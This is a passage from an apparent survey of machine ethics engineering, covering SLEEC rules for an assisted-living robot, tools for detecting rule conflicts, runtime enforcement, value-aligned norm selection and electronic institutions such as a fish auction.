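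Calinescu and colleagues give three rules for ALMI. In ordinary English they come to this:

| Rule | When | Then | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | it is the user's mealtime | tell the user within 10 minutes | the user is occupied, in which case remind them later |
| R2 | the smoke detector sounds | call emergency support within 2 minutes | |
| R3 | a person is on the floor | call emergency support within 4 minutes | the person does not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes |

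### A fall and then a fire

R2 and R3 can contradict each other, even though each rule looks sensible alone. If the user falls at minute 0 and refuses help, R3 forbids the robot from calling until minute 4. If the smoke detector then sounds at minute 1, R2 requires a call by minute 3, so the robot cannot follow both rules.

More generally, an alarm at minute *t* requires a call between *t* and *t* + 2. All of that time falls inside the ban if *t* + 2 ≤ 4, so any alarm in the first two minutes after the fall forces the robot to break a rule. An alarm at minute 3 does not, because the robot can wait for the ban to end at minute 4 and still call before minute 5. (This satisfies both rules, though it also means that the robot waits a full minute before reporting a fire.)

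Calinescu and colleagues propose cutting the ban to one minute, so that the robot can call during the second minute even if the alarm sounds at the moment of the fall. This would reduce the user's autonomy. After every fall, someone who refuses help would be guaranteed one minute without a call instead of four, although hardly any falls coincide with a fire. When the ban ends, R3 neither requires a call nor forbids one, so a refusal guarantees only a delay. A permanent right to refuse would be hard to write, because the language does not allow a "not" without a time limit. Getir Yaman and colleagues included this restriction so that no rule could disable a capability permanently.

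The robot could have kept the four-minute ban if R2 took priority over R3. An extra "unless" clause about smoke would not achieve this, because under the formal semantics in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024), a rule's conditions take their values at the moment of the trigger. Here the trigger is the fall, which happens before the alarm sounds. Calinescu and colleagues describe the finished robot as giving the smoke alarm priority, but their revised rules don't state this priority. If they could write it down, they would not need to shorten the ban.

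R3 has another fault. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the rule forbids the robot to call for help when it is needed most. The same mistake occurred in Ruth's care home, where silence counted as declining help. Calinescu and colleagues correct it by limiting the ban to responsive people who do not assent. The robot therefore needs a new way to check responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and detecting whether the person answers.

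### Four faults in a set of rules

Feng and colleagues define the faults in terms of traces. A trace is one possible history that records every event, the value of every measure and the time of each. L(R) is the set of all traces that break no rule in R.

| Fault | What is wrong | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | in some situation, whatever happens next breaks a rule | in the worst case, no trace in L(R) contains the rule's trigger and condition |
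| Redundancy | removing rule *r* would make no difference | L(R without *r*) ⊆ L(R) |
| Insufficiency | the rules permit something that people want to prevent, *c* | L(R) ∩ L(*c*) ≠ ∅ |
| Over-restrictiveness | the rules exclude something that people want, *p* | L(R) ∩ L(*p*) = ∅ |

Many conflicts arise only in particular situations, and one remains even with the shortened ban. Suppose the smoke detector sounds and the robot still hasn't called ninety seconds later, when the user falls and refuses help. Under R2, the robot has thirty more seconds to call, but the new ban lasts sixty. A robot that calls as soon as it detects smoke avoids this conflict, but R2 allows it to wait.

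The revised R3 may also be insufficient, because nothing requires a call once the ban is over. A conscious person who has refused help could still be lying there an hour later, and the stakeholders may want to prevent that.

Feng and colleagues give an example of rules that are over-restrictive. One rule requires a robot to call support within 10 minutes of a fall, and another requires it to leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. The robot must therefore leave within 25 minutes of the fall. If people want it to stay with the user for at least 30 minutes, it has to break a rule. This problem is easy to miss because neither rule mentions staying.

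### Checking pairs and checking the whole set

Getir Yaman and colleagues check rules in pairs for conflicts and redundancies. They translate each rule into a mathematical description of a process, in which an event called "tock" marks each unit of time. A model checker, a program that explores every sequence of steps a process could take, then examines each pair of rules that have events in common. In one test with 21 rules, only 49 of the 210 possible pairs needed checking, which took less than 40 minutes. Long deadlines slow the checker because every tock multiplies the sequences it has to explore. When the researchers made all the deadlines eight times longer, the redundancy check on those 49 pairs did not finish within six hours.

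Some faults appear only when three or more rules interact. Feng and colleagues describe a rule that the robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, unless the user is underdressed. A second rule, with the same exception, requires the robot to signal that it will open the curtains as soon as it gets the request. A third requires it to open them within 20 minutes of the signal. The second and third rules together make the first redundant, but neither does so alone, so checking the rules in pairs would not reveal the redundancy.

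Feng and colleagues therefore translate the whole set into logic and use a solver to search for a trace that satisfies all of it. This also lets them test for insufficiency and over-restrictiveness. When the solver finds no such trace, their tool highlights the clauses responsible. They tried it on 233 rules from nine projects, including 39 for ALMI, and found 62 problems. The method still misses some conflicts that depend on the situation. Checking rules in pairs also has a practical advantage, since the experts who worked with Getir Yaman and colleagues said that dealing with a large set at once could be overwhelming. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) later tried new features of the whole-set tool with four stakeholders, and report in *LEGOS-SLEEC* that the features helped the stakeholders understand and fix the faults. The tool doesn't yet suggest repairs.

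Many of the faults these checks find have little to do with ethics. In the study by Getir Yaman and colleagues, five experts wrote rules for a firefighting drone and a dressing robot. The dressing robot's three conflicts came mainly from experts writing the same rule with different names for the same capability. The drone's rules had 22 redundancies, largely because the drone could do so little that the experts kept writing similar rules. Fixing such faults before anyone programs a robot is useful, but the number of faults found is a poor measure of how many moral disagreements a tool has brought to light.

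### Making the rules run

In the fourth stage, developers build the rules into the agent. Calinescu and colleagues recommend training it on examples that comply with the rules or violate them, and adding guardrails that block forbidden actions while it runs. They say little about how to program the guardrails.

Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems*, propose a way to do this, called CO-SLEEC. They presented it at AAMAS, the main conference on multi-agent systems. It uses context-oriented programming, where programmers write several versions of a procedure and the program switches between them as circumstances change. Each SLEEC rule becomes one procedure. The default version carries out the "then" part, and each "unless" clause adds a layer with another version. One version of the curtain procedure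 opens the curtains, another refuses and explains why, and a third warns the user and then opens them. While the robot is running, one component monitors the circumstances and another activates the right layer. When a request arrives, the robot uses the active layer's version.

This design lets ethicists and lawyers write the rules without touching the robot's other software, although they would still need a programmer whenever a new clause calls for a new response. The three-page abstract reports no evaluation, so CO-SLEEC remains a design with no published evidence of how well it works.

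De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) report measurements for a closely related system in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*. The rules run in a separate program, which monitors the robot and sends it instructions when a rule applies. They wrote nine rules for a robot that helps diabetic patients with diet and exercise in a rehabilitation centre. Then they generated 750 random combinations of circumstances and compared the program's instructions with what the rules prescribed. The instructions matched in all 750 cases and took an average of 76 milliseconds to reach the robot.

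The test shows only that the system applies its nine rules correctly, although De Sanctis and colleagues conclude that it is effective at enforcing ethical principles. The researchers entered the circumstances directly to keep the robot's perception from affecting the results, so the test could not show whether a robot can tell a patient in pain from one who is resting. The researchers also demonstrated one rule on a humanoid robot, but this prototype does not yet handle time limits. That would be a serious gap for ALMI, because R2 and R3 consist largely of time limits.

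Running the rules also exposes an ambiguity in the word "unless". *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) points out that earlier work read it as "or", which leads to logical inconsistencies when a rule has more than one exception. Another difficulty is the order of the exceptions. One of the rehabilitation robot's rules covers a patient who is not exercising. By default, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. The exceptions are, in order:

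- if the patient did too few repetitions, encourage them;
- if the robot has already encouraged them, ask how they want to go on;
- if the exercises have caused physical problems, suspend the session and alert a nurse.

Suppose a patient stops early with a sore knee before the robot has given any encouragement. In the formula that Casadei and colleagues use, a clause applies only if the conditions of all the earlier clauses hold too. Since the robot hasn't yet encouraged the patient, the clause about physical problems does not apply, and the robot urges the patient to carry on. Calinescu and colleagues apply the outermost exception whose condition holds, so on their reading the robot stops and alerts a nurse. Casadei and colleagues also describe the rule this way in their prose. De Sanctis and colleagues want encouragement to come first, to avoid needless interruptions, and they leave severe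 physical problems to the robot's ordinary programming. That choice is defensible, but a physiotherapist who approved the rule in English could easily have thought it put injuries first.

The last stage, verification, checks a model of the agent's design against the rules. Calinescu and colleagues imagine that ALMI's engineers have mistakenly let the robot finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. The verification tool produces a trace in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. It takes the robot three minutes to abandon the ingredients and two more to call for help, so it misses R3's four-minute limit. Once a design passes, other tools can generate code from it. But verification guarantees only that the model follows the rules, so a real robot can still break R3 if its camera fails to detect the fall.

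### Does assent stand for autonomy?

Assent is a reasonable proxy in the simplest case, where a clear-headed adult says yes or no to a call. But ALMI's users have mild cognitive impairments, and someone who is confused or frightened after a fall may refuse help they would normally want. They may also accept help they would normally refuse. Ruth might calmly tell the home in advance that she does not want a nurse for every slip, then say yes to one in a panic. In that case, it isn't obvious that respecting her autonomy means acting on the yes.

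People also change their minds. Suppose the user falls, says no, and thirty seconds later realises that her hip hurts and asks the robot to call. Because the conditions are fixed at the moment of the fall, the original R3 forbids the call for another three and a half minutes. A rule meant to protect her autonomy then stops the robot from doing what she asks. The shorter ban serves autonomy better here, but it gives less protection to someone who keeps refusing.

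Getir Yaman and colleagues define a measure as a query whose answer is always immediately available, and the measure humanAssents is either true or false. But a person on the floor may take twenty seconds to answer, and until then neither value applies. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge a related timing problem, that a person's consent may hold for days or weeks while a robot makes decisions in fractions of a second.

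Experts do not always agree on which principle a proxy represents. De Sanctis and colleagues asked four academics to review a rule that stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent. Two thought the rule protected the patient's autonomy, while another thought it merely reflected a legal requirement, and the team adopted the legal reading. The robot behaves the same way under either reading. But if the law changed, a team that had recorded the rule as purely legal might delete it, whereas recording it as protecting autonomy would have given them a reason to keep it.

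Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that a set of rules about privacy does not capture everything that respect for privacy involves. The later stages work only with the rules, so they cannot recover whatever the rules leave out. The check for insufficiency partly remedies this. If a team thinks of cases where having a user's assent does not amount to respecting her autonomy, such as when she has changed her mind, it can list them as things to prevent and test the rules against them.

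### Who writes the rules

Townsend and colleagues want a broad group to write the rules, including users, carers, community leaders and members of the public. The groups in the published studies were much narrower. Getir Yaman and colleagues recruited five experts in ethics, law, psychology and engineering. Feng and colleagues divided their own author list into those who had built the method and eight who acted as stakeholders. Three of the eight were engineers, and the others came from law, ethics, philosophy, psychology and safety analysis. The four reviewers for De Sanctis and colleagues worked in computer science or related areas, and all had published on SLEEC. Potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped define ALMI's tasks, but Calinescu and colleagues do not say that these people also decided how long the robot should respect a refusal.

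This matters because the process leaves the hardest decisions to the group's judgement. When two principles conflict, Townsend and colleagues ask the stakeholders which is more important in that context. For the dressing robot, they decided that privacy outweighs autonomy when the user is undressed, and that severe distress outweighs privacy. But some people would rather endure severe distress than have the neighbours see them naked. A lawyer and an ethicist can identify this question, but they have no special authority on how a particular resident would answer it. De Sanctis and colleagues point out that their system allows different rules for different users, so a home could ask each resident.

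A larger group would also disagree more. Townsend and colleagues expect some disagreements to remain, and suggest identifying them and adopting a policy for how to proceed. Calinescu and colleagues list disagreement among stakeholders as a possible reason to cancel a project, and call for better ways to negotiate and for agreed criteria on when to stop.

### Consistent but wrong

Imagine a care robot with a single rule, which forbids it to call anyone for an hour after a person falls. The rule conflicts with nothing and is not redundant. A check for insufficiency would expose the problem only if somebody had listed an hour on the floor as something to prevent. The tools can compare the rules with people's stated aims, but they cannot detect that an aim is missing or bad. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023) work out a logic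 for SLEEC rules and accept that somebody still has to review the ethics of the entire system.

The checks are no better at choosing between repairs. Calinescu and colleagues resolved the clash between the fall and the fire by shortening the ban from four minutes to one. They could instead have extended the deadline for reporting a fire from two minutes to five. Either change leaves the robot at least one minute in which it may call when an alarm follows a fall, so a conflict checker would treat that case as solved. But shortening the ban takes three minutes away from a person who wants to be left alone, while extending the deadline lets the robot wait three minutes longer before it reports a fire. Most people would find the choice easy after comparing how each change affects safety and autonomy, but a SLEEC rule contains no information about either.

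## Choosing norms that serve stated values

A designer choosing between two repairs to a set of rules has to estimate how each would affect values such as safety and autonomy, and then decide how much each value matters. Several research groups have turned this comparison into a simple calculation, in which nearly all the difficulty is in obtaining the numbers.

### Norms as limits, values as goals

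In *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, Sileno and Zurek (2026) propose that norms mark out the acceptable actions and values rank them. In a situation *s*, the agent takes the action

a*(s) = argmax v(s, a), subject to (s, a) ∈ AR

The number v(*s*, *a*) measures how well action *a* serves a value in situation *s*, and argmax picks the action with the highest number. AR, the acceptable region, contains every situation-action pair that complies with the norms.

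Whether an action that the norms don't mention is acceptable depends on a default. Suppose that after a fall the care robot can call the nurse (scoring 0.6), ask Ruth whether she wants help (0.7), or send live video of her bedroom to the nurse's phone (0.9). The home's norms permit calling and asking but don't mention video. Under a permissive default, any action the norms don't forbid is acceptable, so the robot sends the video. Under a restrictive default, only actions the norms explicitly permit or require are acceptable, so the robot asks Ruth. The restrictive default blocks harmful actions that nobody foresaw, but it also blocks harmless ones, such as switching on the light.

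If the norms oblige the robot to call but include no rule about waiting, waiting still counts as acceptable under the permissive default. The designer has to add a rule that an obligation to do one thing forbids the alternatives. Sileno and Zurek leave this to whichever logic of obligation the designer adopts.

Sileno and Zurek argue that norms are useful even when values can rank actions, because conduct is easier to check than consequences. The home can check a log to see whether the robot called within two minutes, but it may take months to find out whether residents are safer, and even then the cause may be unclear.

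Sometimes no action is acceptable, such as when a fall and a fire make two rules conflict. Sileno and Zurek would then add a priority between the rules for that situation, guided by the values at stake.

Sileno and Zurek also find a place in this scheme for four ethical theories:

- Virtue ethics concerns how one agent combines several roles. A nurse who is also Ruth's niece has a duty of confidentiality in one role and a duty to keep the family informed in the other. Practical wisdom is the function that balances the values of both roles and settles their conflicts.
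- Contractualism concerns whether an individual accepts the group's norms. An obligation is strongly acceptable to someone if it meets their minimum for every value, weakly acceptable if it meets only some of these minimums, and strongly unacceptable if it meets none. A duty to call after every fall might meet Ruth's minimum for safety but not for privacy.
- Discourse ethics requires the group to take account of the people whom a policy harms.
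- Care ethics requires the group to set up protection once it has recognised that someone is suffering or vulnerable.

The mapping is a useful checklist, but it leaves out much of the theories. Contractualist philosophers usually ask whether people could reasonably reject a rule, while this version records only whether they do. Sileno and Zurek say they simplified the theories deliberately. They call their formalisation a sketch, leave discourse ethics and care ethics to future work, and report no experiment. They cite how the theories complement one another as initial evidence for the framework, but this evidence is weak because they wrote the simplified definitions themselves.

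Norms can also rule out the best action, so someone has to keep assessing them. Sileno and Zurek do not work out how to compare sets of norms, but earlier work does.

### How far a norm serves a value

Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, define a value by the changes that a person welcomes. For a value *v*, Prf(s, s′) is a number between −1 and 1 for how much the person prefers the new state of the world s′ to the old state s. A norm changes what happens next, and therefore which sequences of states, or paths, are possible. The norm's alignment with the value is the average preference over every step of every path:

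Algn(n, v) = (sum of Prf over all steps of all paths under *n*) ÷ (total number of steps)

In the care home, norm A might require the robot to call a nurse as soon as anyone falls. Norm B might require it to ask first, and to call only if the resident says yes or doesn't answer. This example compares the norms on two paths, a harmless slip and an injury, each with two steps. After a slip, norm A brings a nurse into the room, while under norm B the resident declines and gets up. After an injury, a nurse comes under either norm, but later under norm B. The scores below are invented.

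| Step | A, safety | A, privacy | B, safety | B, privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip: the robot responds | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Slip: what follows | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Injury: the robot responds | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Injury: what follows | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| **Alignment (average)** | **0.6** | **−0.4** | **0.2** | **0.2** |

If safety has 70 per cent of the weight and privacy 30 per cent, norm A scores 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.30 and norm B scores 0.20, so the home should adopt A. If the two values have equal weight, A scores 0.10 and B still scores 0.20, so the home should adopt B. The ranking changes when safety's weight crosses 60 per cent.

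This calculation treats slips and injuries as equally common, because the formula gives every path the same weight. If there were nine slips for every injury, norm B would score higher even with 70 per cent of the weight on safety, by 0.27 to 0.11, and norm A would score higher only if safety had more than about 85 per cent. In this example, misjudging how often people hurt themselves can affect the choice of norm as much as a considerable disagreement about ethics. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weighting is unrealistic and suggest using probabilities where designers know them.

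Ruth's scores would also differ from the manager's, and somebody has to combine them. Sierra and colleagues point out that the order of combining them can change the result. Suppose one resident scores a norm 0.8 for safety and −0.6 for privacy, and another scores it 0.2 and 0.4. If the home averages each resident's scores and then takes the lower average, to protect whoever is worse off, the norm gets 0.1. If it takes the lower score for each value and then averages those, the norm gets −0.2. The same opinions can therefore make the norm aligned or misaligned, depending on the order. Averaging at both steps avoids the problem, but lets one person's gain make up for another's loss.

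Even people who agree on the name of a value may rank norms differently. Sierra and colleagues tested three tax norms on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 9 and the other player gets nothing. One norm imposed no tax, another took a third of every gain, and an incremental tax took 3 from a gain of 6, 5 from a gain of 9 and nothing from smaller gains. One player always made the same choice, while the other chose at random.

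When equality meant a small relative gap between the players' totals, the incremental tax always ranked first. The flat tax did no better than no tax, because taking a third from both players leaves the relative gap unchanged. But for a player who always cooperated and considered only personal gain, the incremental tax ranked last. Sierra and colleagues include this focus on personal gain as one of four ways to model a preference about equality, though its connection to equality is unclear.

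Adding safety to privacy assumes that both can be put on one scale, and Sierra and colleagues accept in a footnote that their view of values eventually commits them to this. Perhaps no number of undisturbed nights is equivalent to an hour on the floor with a broken hip, but the home still has to choose a time limit, and any limit gives up some of one value for the other. The weights at least let residents see the trade-off and argue about it. They mislead people who treat them as measurements of something that existed before the home chose them.

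### From a ranking of values to a set of norms

People often find it easier to rank values than to weight them. In *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023) use a ranking of values to compute which norms to adopt from a list of candidates.

They begin with actions. For each value, one number between −1 and 1 states how praiseworthy it is to perform an action, and another how praiseworthy it is to skip it. An obligation promotes the value by half the difference:

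promotion = (score for performing − score for skipping) ÷ 2

A negative result means the norm demotes the value. A prohibition gets the obligation's number with the opposite sign. A permission gets a fraction of the obligation's number, and the designer chooses the fraction.

The ranking then becomes a set of weights. The lowest-ranked value gets a weight of 1, and each higher value gets the sum of all the weights below it plus 1, which gives 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A norm's score is the weighted sum of how much it promotes each value. A standard solver picks the set of norms with the highest total score, but it cannot pick two norms that contradict each other or two where one already covers the other.

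In Serramia and colleagues' running example, people walking through a public place find rubbish in their way. Civility ranks above timeliness, so it has a weight of 2. Cleaning up the rubbish scores 0.8 for civility and leaving it scores 0, so an obligation to clean it up promotes civility by 0.4.

| Candidate norm | Civility | Timeliness | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People may kick the rubbish aside | −1 | 1 | −1 |
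| People must clean up rubbish in their way | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| People must clean up all the rubbish they see | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |

No two of these norms can go together, so the solver picks the duty to clean up what is in the way.

This result depends on giving civility a weight of 2, but any weight above 1 would put it ahead of timeliness. Between 1 and 1.25, every norm scores below zero, so the best choice is to adopt none. Between 1.25 and 5, the best choice is a duty to clean up rubbish that is in the way, and above 5, it is a duty to clean up all the rubbish people see. All three outcomes are consistent with the designer's ranking. Serramia and colleagues say there is no universal way to turn a ranking into weights, so a designer should at least try several.

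### Values or opinions?

Serramia and colleagues also applied the method to data from the European Values Study, a large survey repeated every nine years. They considered whether Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic should permit or prohibit adoption by homosexual couples, and divorce when justified. The two values were religion and permissiveness. Each country's weight for religion was the share of respondents who called religion important in their lives, and its weight for permissiveness was the share who did not. To estimate how far each value supports or opposes adoption, the researchers used how strongly respondents in the matching group agreed that homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples. For divorce, they used each group's answers to a question on whether it can be justified.

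| Country | Weight of religion | Score for permitting adoption | Score for permitting divorce | Norms selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.70 | permit both |
| Albania | 0.72 | −0.62 | −0.29 | prohibit both |
| Czech Republic | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.25 | permit both |

Serramia and colleagues conclude that a ranking of values is not enough, because people in different countries also interpret the values differently. Swedes who considered religion important approved of adoption (0.44), while Albanians who did not consider it important disapproved (−0.58).

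According to the model, permitting adoption demotes permissiveness in Albania. This makes little sense for the value itself, and it arises because the researchers used the opinions of non-religious people to represent permissiveness. The weights also remove the values from the calculation, because multiplying each group's average answer by its share of respondents and adding the results gives the average answer of the whole sample, apart from missing answers. The method therefore recommends whatever the average respondent approves of.

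Serramia and colleagues present the case as an illustration, and the general method does not require weights of this kind. But the case shows how easily a calculation about values can become an opinion poll. The couples who want to adopt have far more at stake than other respondents, yet their answers count the same. A legislator who thinks equal treatment should not depend on a majority would have to make it a constraint, in Sileno and Zurek's sense, before optimising.

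### Too many mediocre norms

Adding up scores has another drawback. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, who invented the method, warn in *Value-aligned AI* that several "mediocre norms" can outscore one that serves the most important value. Suppose the care home ranks safety above privacy and privacy above quiet, which gives weights of 4, 2 and 1. A norm that promotes safety by 0.5 scores 2. Five norms that each promote quiet by 0.5 score 2.5 together. If the home must choose between the safety norm and the five quiet norms, the solver picks the five quiet norms.

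They now prefer a method without numbers, which they introduced in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (2020). It ranks norms by how highly people rank the values those norms promote, then ranks sets of norms in a similar way. This works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first is the same, so no number of norms about quiet can displace the norm about safety.

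The original version of the method records only whether a norm promotes a value. A norm that shortens a resident's time on the floor by one second therefore counts as much as one that shortens it by an hour, and either can outrank a large gain in privacy. Serramia and colleagues suggest adding labels for different degrees of promotion, which would help distinguish the one-second gain from the hour-long one. The method also still needs a ranking of values, so a home that cannot decide whether safety matters more than dignity cannot use it.

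Riad, Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023) keep the values separate and search for norms that serve several at once, for agents who hold different values. A search with separate objectives usually ends with several sets of norms, none better than another on every value. People still have to choose a set, but they can see what they would give up with each one. This is probably the most honest way to handle values that are hard to compare, as long as there are few enough sets to discuss.

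### Letting a program write the numbers

Serramia and colleagues' methods all need somebody to propose the norms and state how each relates to the values. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, let a program set the details of the norms and then simulate the results. Their example is a society of 200 agents, split into five equal groups by wealth, in which ten agents always try to evade tax. Four norms govern the tax rate for each group, each group's share of the money paid back, the chance of catching an evader, and the fine.

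Both values are functions of the society's state. Equality is 1 − 2 × the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and approaches 1 when one person has everything. Fairness is meant to reflect the idea that evaders should suffer for evading, so its score rises with the proportion of evaders in the poorest fifth. A genetic algorithm searches for good settings by repeatedly combining the best candidates so far. It scores each candidate by the average final state of 500 simulated runs of ten rounds each.

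| What the search maximised | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| The two scores multiplied | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| The lower of the two scores | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The search does well on whichever value it maximises. The norms optimised for equality narrow the range of wealth, but they let most evaders become the richest agents in the society. The norms in the last two rows are reasonable compromises, and no simulation can establish whether a gain of 0.03 in equality is worth a loss of 0.14 in fairness.

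The norms for fairness are more troubling, because few people would call their results fair. They take 72 per cent of the wealth of the second-richest group and 66 per cent of that of the richest, where undetected evaders end up, and pay most of it to the groups below, rather than catching more evaders and fining them heavily. Their fine is the lowest of the four sets. The poorest fifth gets back only 2 per cent of the fund, so evaders who fall into it stay there. Many law-abiding agents also become poor, but this doesn't lower the score, which counts only where the evaders finish.

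Montes and Sierra provide a way to notice such problems with the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It divides the credit for a result among the norms by averaging how much each norm adds to every possible combination of the others. For fairness, the norm on paying money back received a credit of 0.45, about the same as catching evaders (0.46) or fining them (0.42). A norm that applies to everyone therefore did about as much to "punish evaders" as the norms that target them, which should prompt a designer to re-examine the definition of fairness.

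A care home could make the same mistake. If it counts a visit as unwanted only when a resident complains, a norm requiring complaints in writing would raise its privacy score by discouraging complaints, even if residents had just as many unwanted visits.

The simulation could also be wrong about behaviour. The ten evaders always evade and the other 190 agents always pay, whatever the tax, so the norms in the table are the best for a society that doesn't react to them. Real people facing a rate of 72 per cent would have a strong reason to hide their wealth or leave. Montes and Sierra left out such reasoning to keep the example simple, and they expect the best norms to depend on how the agents decide.

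*Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, 2026) applies a similar search to agents driven by large language models, evolving sets of norms for them in a survival simulation. A stability score between 0 and 1 combined productivity, survival and conflict. The instruction to be "helpful, harmless, honest" scored 0.249, norms that the language model Claude 4.5 Opus wrote knowing the objective scored 0.332, and the best evolved set scored 0.556. Kumar reports a 123 per cent improvement over "human-designed baselines", but that figure is relative to the vague instruction. The improvement over Claude's norms was about 67 per cent.

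That is a substantial gain, and the evolved norms also eliminated conflict. But under them only 0.9 per cent of the agents' actions were social, compared with 62.2 per cent under norms that led agents to talk more. Talking so little is efficient if only output, survival and peace matter. But a care home whose residents hardly spoke to one another would be a bad one, and a score based on those three things would not reflect that.

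Designers still influence norms when agents vote on them. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compares evolved norms with norms that language-model agents amend by voting. In the voting instructions, the designer asks the agents to consider whether an amendment will improve stability and cooperation, and so suggests what they should value.

### Checking the measure against people

Noriega and Plaza, in *Four Settings and a Proposal*, describe a design process that partly guards against a bad measure. The stakeholders agree on names for the values, such as safety, and then on goals, observable indicators, and the norms and other devices that will promote the values. In their example of a city traffic system, they expect "safety" to mean different things to residents, car manufacturers and the city government. They therefore want the designers to assess the system by both the agreed indicators and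 each group's own. The designers check whether the system meets its goals, whether it does so at a reasonable cost, and whether the stakeholders are satisfied. Satisfaction is a useful check because people can object to a result that no indicator covers. For example, complaints from the law-abiding agents who became poor in Montes and Sierra's model would have quickly exposed the flaw in its measure of fairness.

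The process depends on stakeholders agreeing at every stage. Noriega and Plaza accept that the project may have to end if stakeholders cannot agree even on which values to include and in what order. In a home with residents like Ruth and a nervous manager, people might agree on the names of the values but disagree about every number.

Even well-chosen norms do not last, because residents come and go, and people change their minds about what matters. Ajmeri and colleagues observe that methods for revising norms usually respond to poor compliance or poor results, not to a mismatch with people's values. They suggest using violations as evidence of such a mismatch. One nurse who ignores a call from the robot may just be busy, but if nurses regularly ignore calls about residents who are already back on their feet, the home should reconsider the norm. But norms that change every week would leave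 staff unsure what to expect from the robot or one another.

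## Roles, monitoring and sanctions in a computational institution

Chosen norms have no effect until somebody assigns the roles, records what happens and responds to violations. Researchers have built software that does much of this for groups whose members they do not control. *Communicating Open Systems*, by d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, formally specifies one detailed design, the electronic institution.

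Agents in an electronic institution interact only by sending messages. The designers divide the institution's activities into scenes, such as registering, bidding and paying. In each scene, a protocol specifies which role may send which message and when, and a network of scenes determines where each role may go next. The software checks every message against the protocol, and a message that violates it has no effect. The software cannot inspect or control how an agent reasons, so it applies the same checks to all agents, including careless and dishonest ones.

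### One box of fish

The main example is the traditional fish auction of Mediterranean harbours, where an auctioneer calls falling prices until a buyer accepts one. The software version allows one auctioneer and up to 100 buyers, and no agent may play both roles. Suppose the auctioneer offers a box of hake at €80, the seller's reserve price is €50, and the price falls by €5 whenever 200 milliseconds pass without a bid. (The time limit comes from the specification, but the prices and names here are invented.)

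1. Nobody bids at €80, so the auctioneer calls €75.
2. Ana bids €75 but has only €60 of credit. The software discards her bid and leaves the bidding open.
3. Nobody else bids, so the price falls to €70. Bruno has €90 of credit and bids. The software accepts the bid, and the auctioneer declares the sale.
4. The software reduces Bruno's credit to €20 and credits the auctioneer with a fee. At 4 per cent, this is €2.80.
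5. Bruno tries to leave the market. Only buyers who have bought nothing may go straight to the exit, so he has to go to the settlement scene, where he collects his invoice and his fish.

The traditional market has harsher rules for Ana. The auctioneer restarts the round at a higher price, and Ana cannot return until the accounting office restores her credit. The worked specification leaves out these rules, as well as ties between buyers.

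The software also applies its designers' mistakes. In the published rules, the auctioneer may declare a sale only when the price is at or below the reserve, but other rules keep every price on offer above it. A program that followed these rules literally would never sell any fish. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the condition belongs in the rule for withdrawing an unsold box.

### World, institution and technology

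Pablo Noriega, Harko Verhagen, Julian Padget and Mark d'Inverno developed this idea into online institutions, which can include people as well as programs. Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues count Uber and Amazon as examples in *Addressing the Value Alignment Problem through Online Institutions*. Participants join and leave, all their interactions pass through the system's interface, and they share one record of current facts. Only actions and events that the institution recognises can change that record.

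*Ethical Online AI Systems through Conscientious Design* (Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues, 2021) describes conscientious design, a method for building such systems. It relies on the WIT pattern, which separates three views of one system. The world (W) is the part of real life that matters to the system, the institution (I) is the set of rules, and the technology (T) is the software that runs them. Designers have to get the links between each pair of views right, in both directions.

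The care home shows how each link can fail. Ruth kneels to look for her glasses, and the institution counts this as a fall, so the link between world and institution is wrong. The norm requires a call within two minutes of a fall, but a programmer has set the clock to start only after the robot finishes questioning Ruth, so the technology does not implement the institution. Or the robot sends the call correctly, but the nurse's phone is dead, so the output never reaches the world. Each failure needs a different repair, though the manager might say in all three cases that "the robot got it wrong".

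Noriega and colleagues call an institution cohesive when its three views change together. The flat battery breaks this cohesion, because the log contains a call but nobody knows that Ruth is on the floor. Noriega and colleagues also require integrity, which means that outsiders cannot enter without admission or corrupt the data. Their third requirement is compatibility with the law, technical standards and social practices around the system.

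### Eleven heuristics and a ticket office

The WIT pattern helps to locate faults but does not supply the values. *Design heuristics for ethical online institutions*, by Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues, proposes eleven heuristics for supplying them and applies these to Easyrider, an imagined ticketing service. Through Easyrider, a railway sells tickets to travel agencies, which are programs that resell them to passengers. The design involves an owner (the railway), an engineer, and users (the agencies and passengers).

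| | Heuristic | In Easyrider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work in repeated rounds | begin with the most important values and refine them later |
| 2 | Involve the owner, engineer and users at different phases | the railway starts the design, and users' values come first when the system is evaluated |
| 3 | Let assessment drive the work | ask early how passengers would judge whether the service is flexible |
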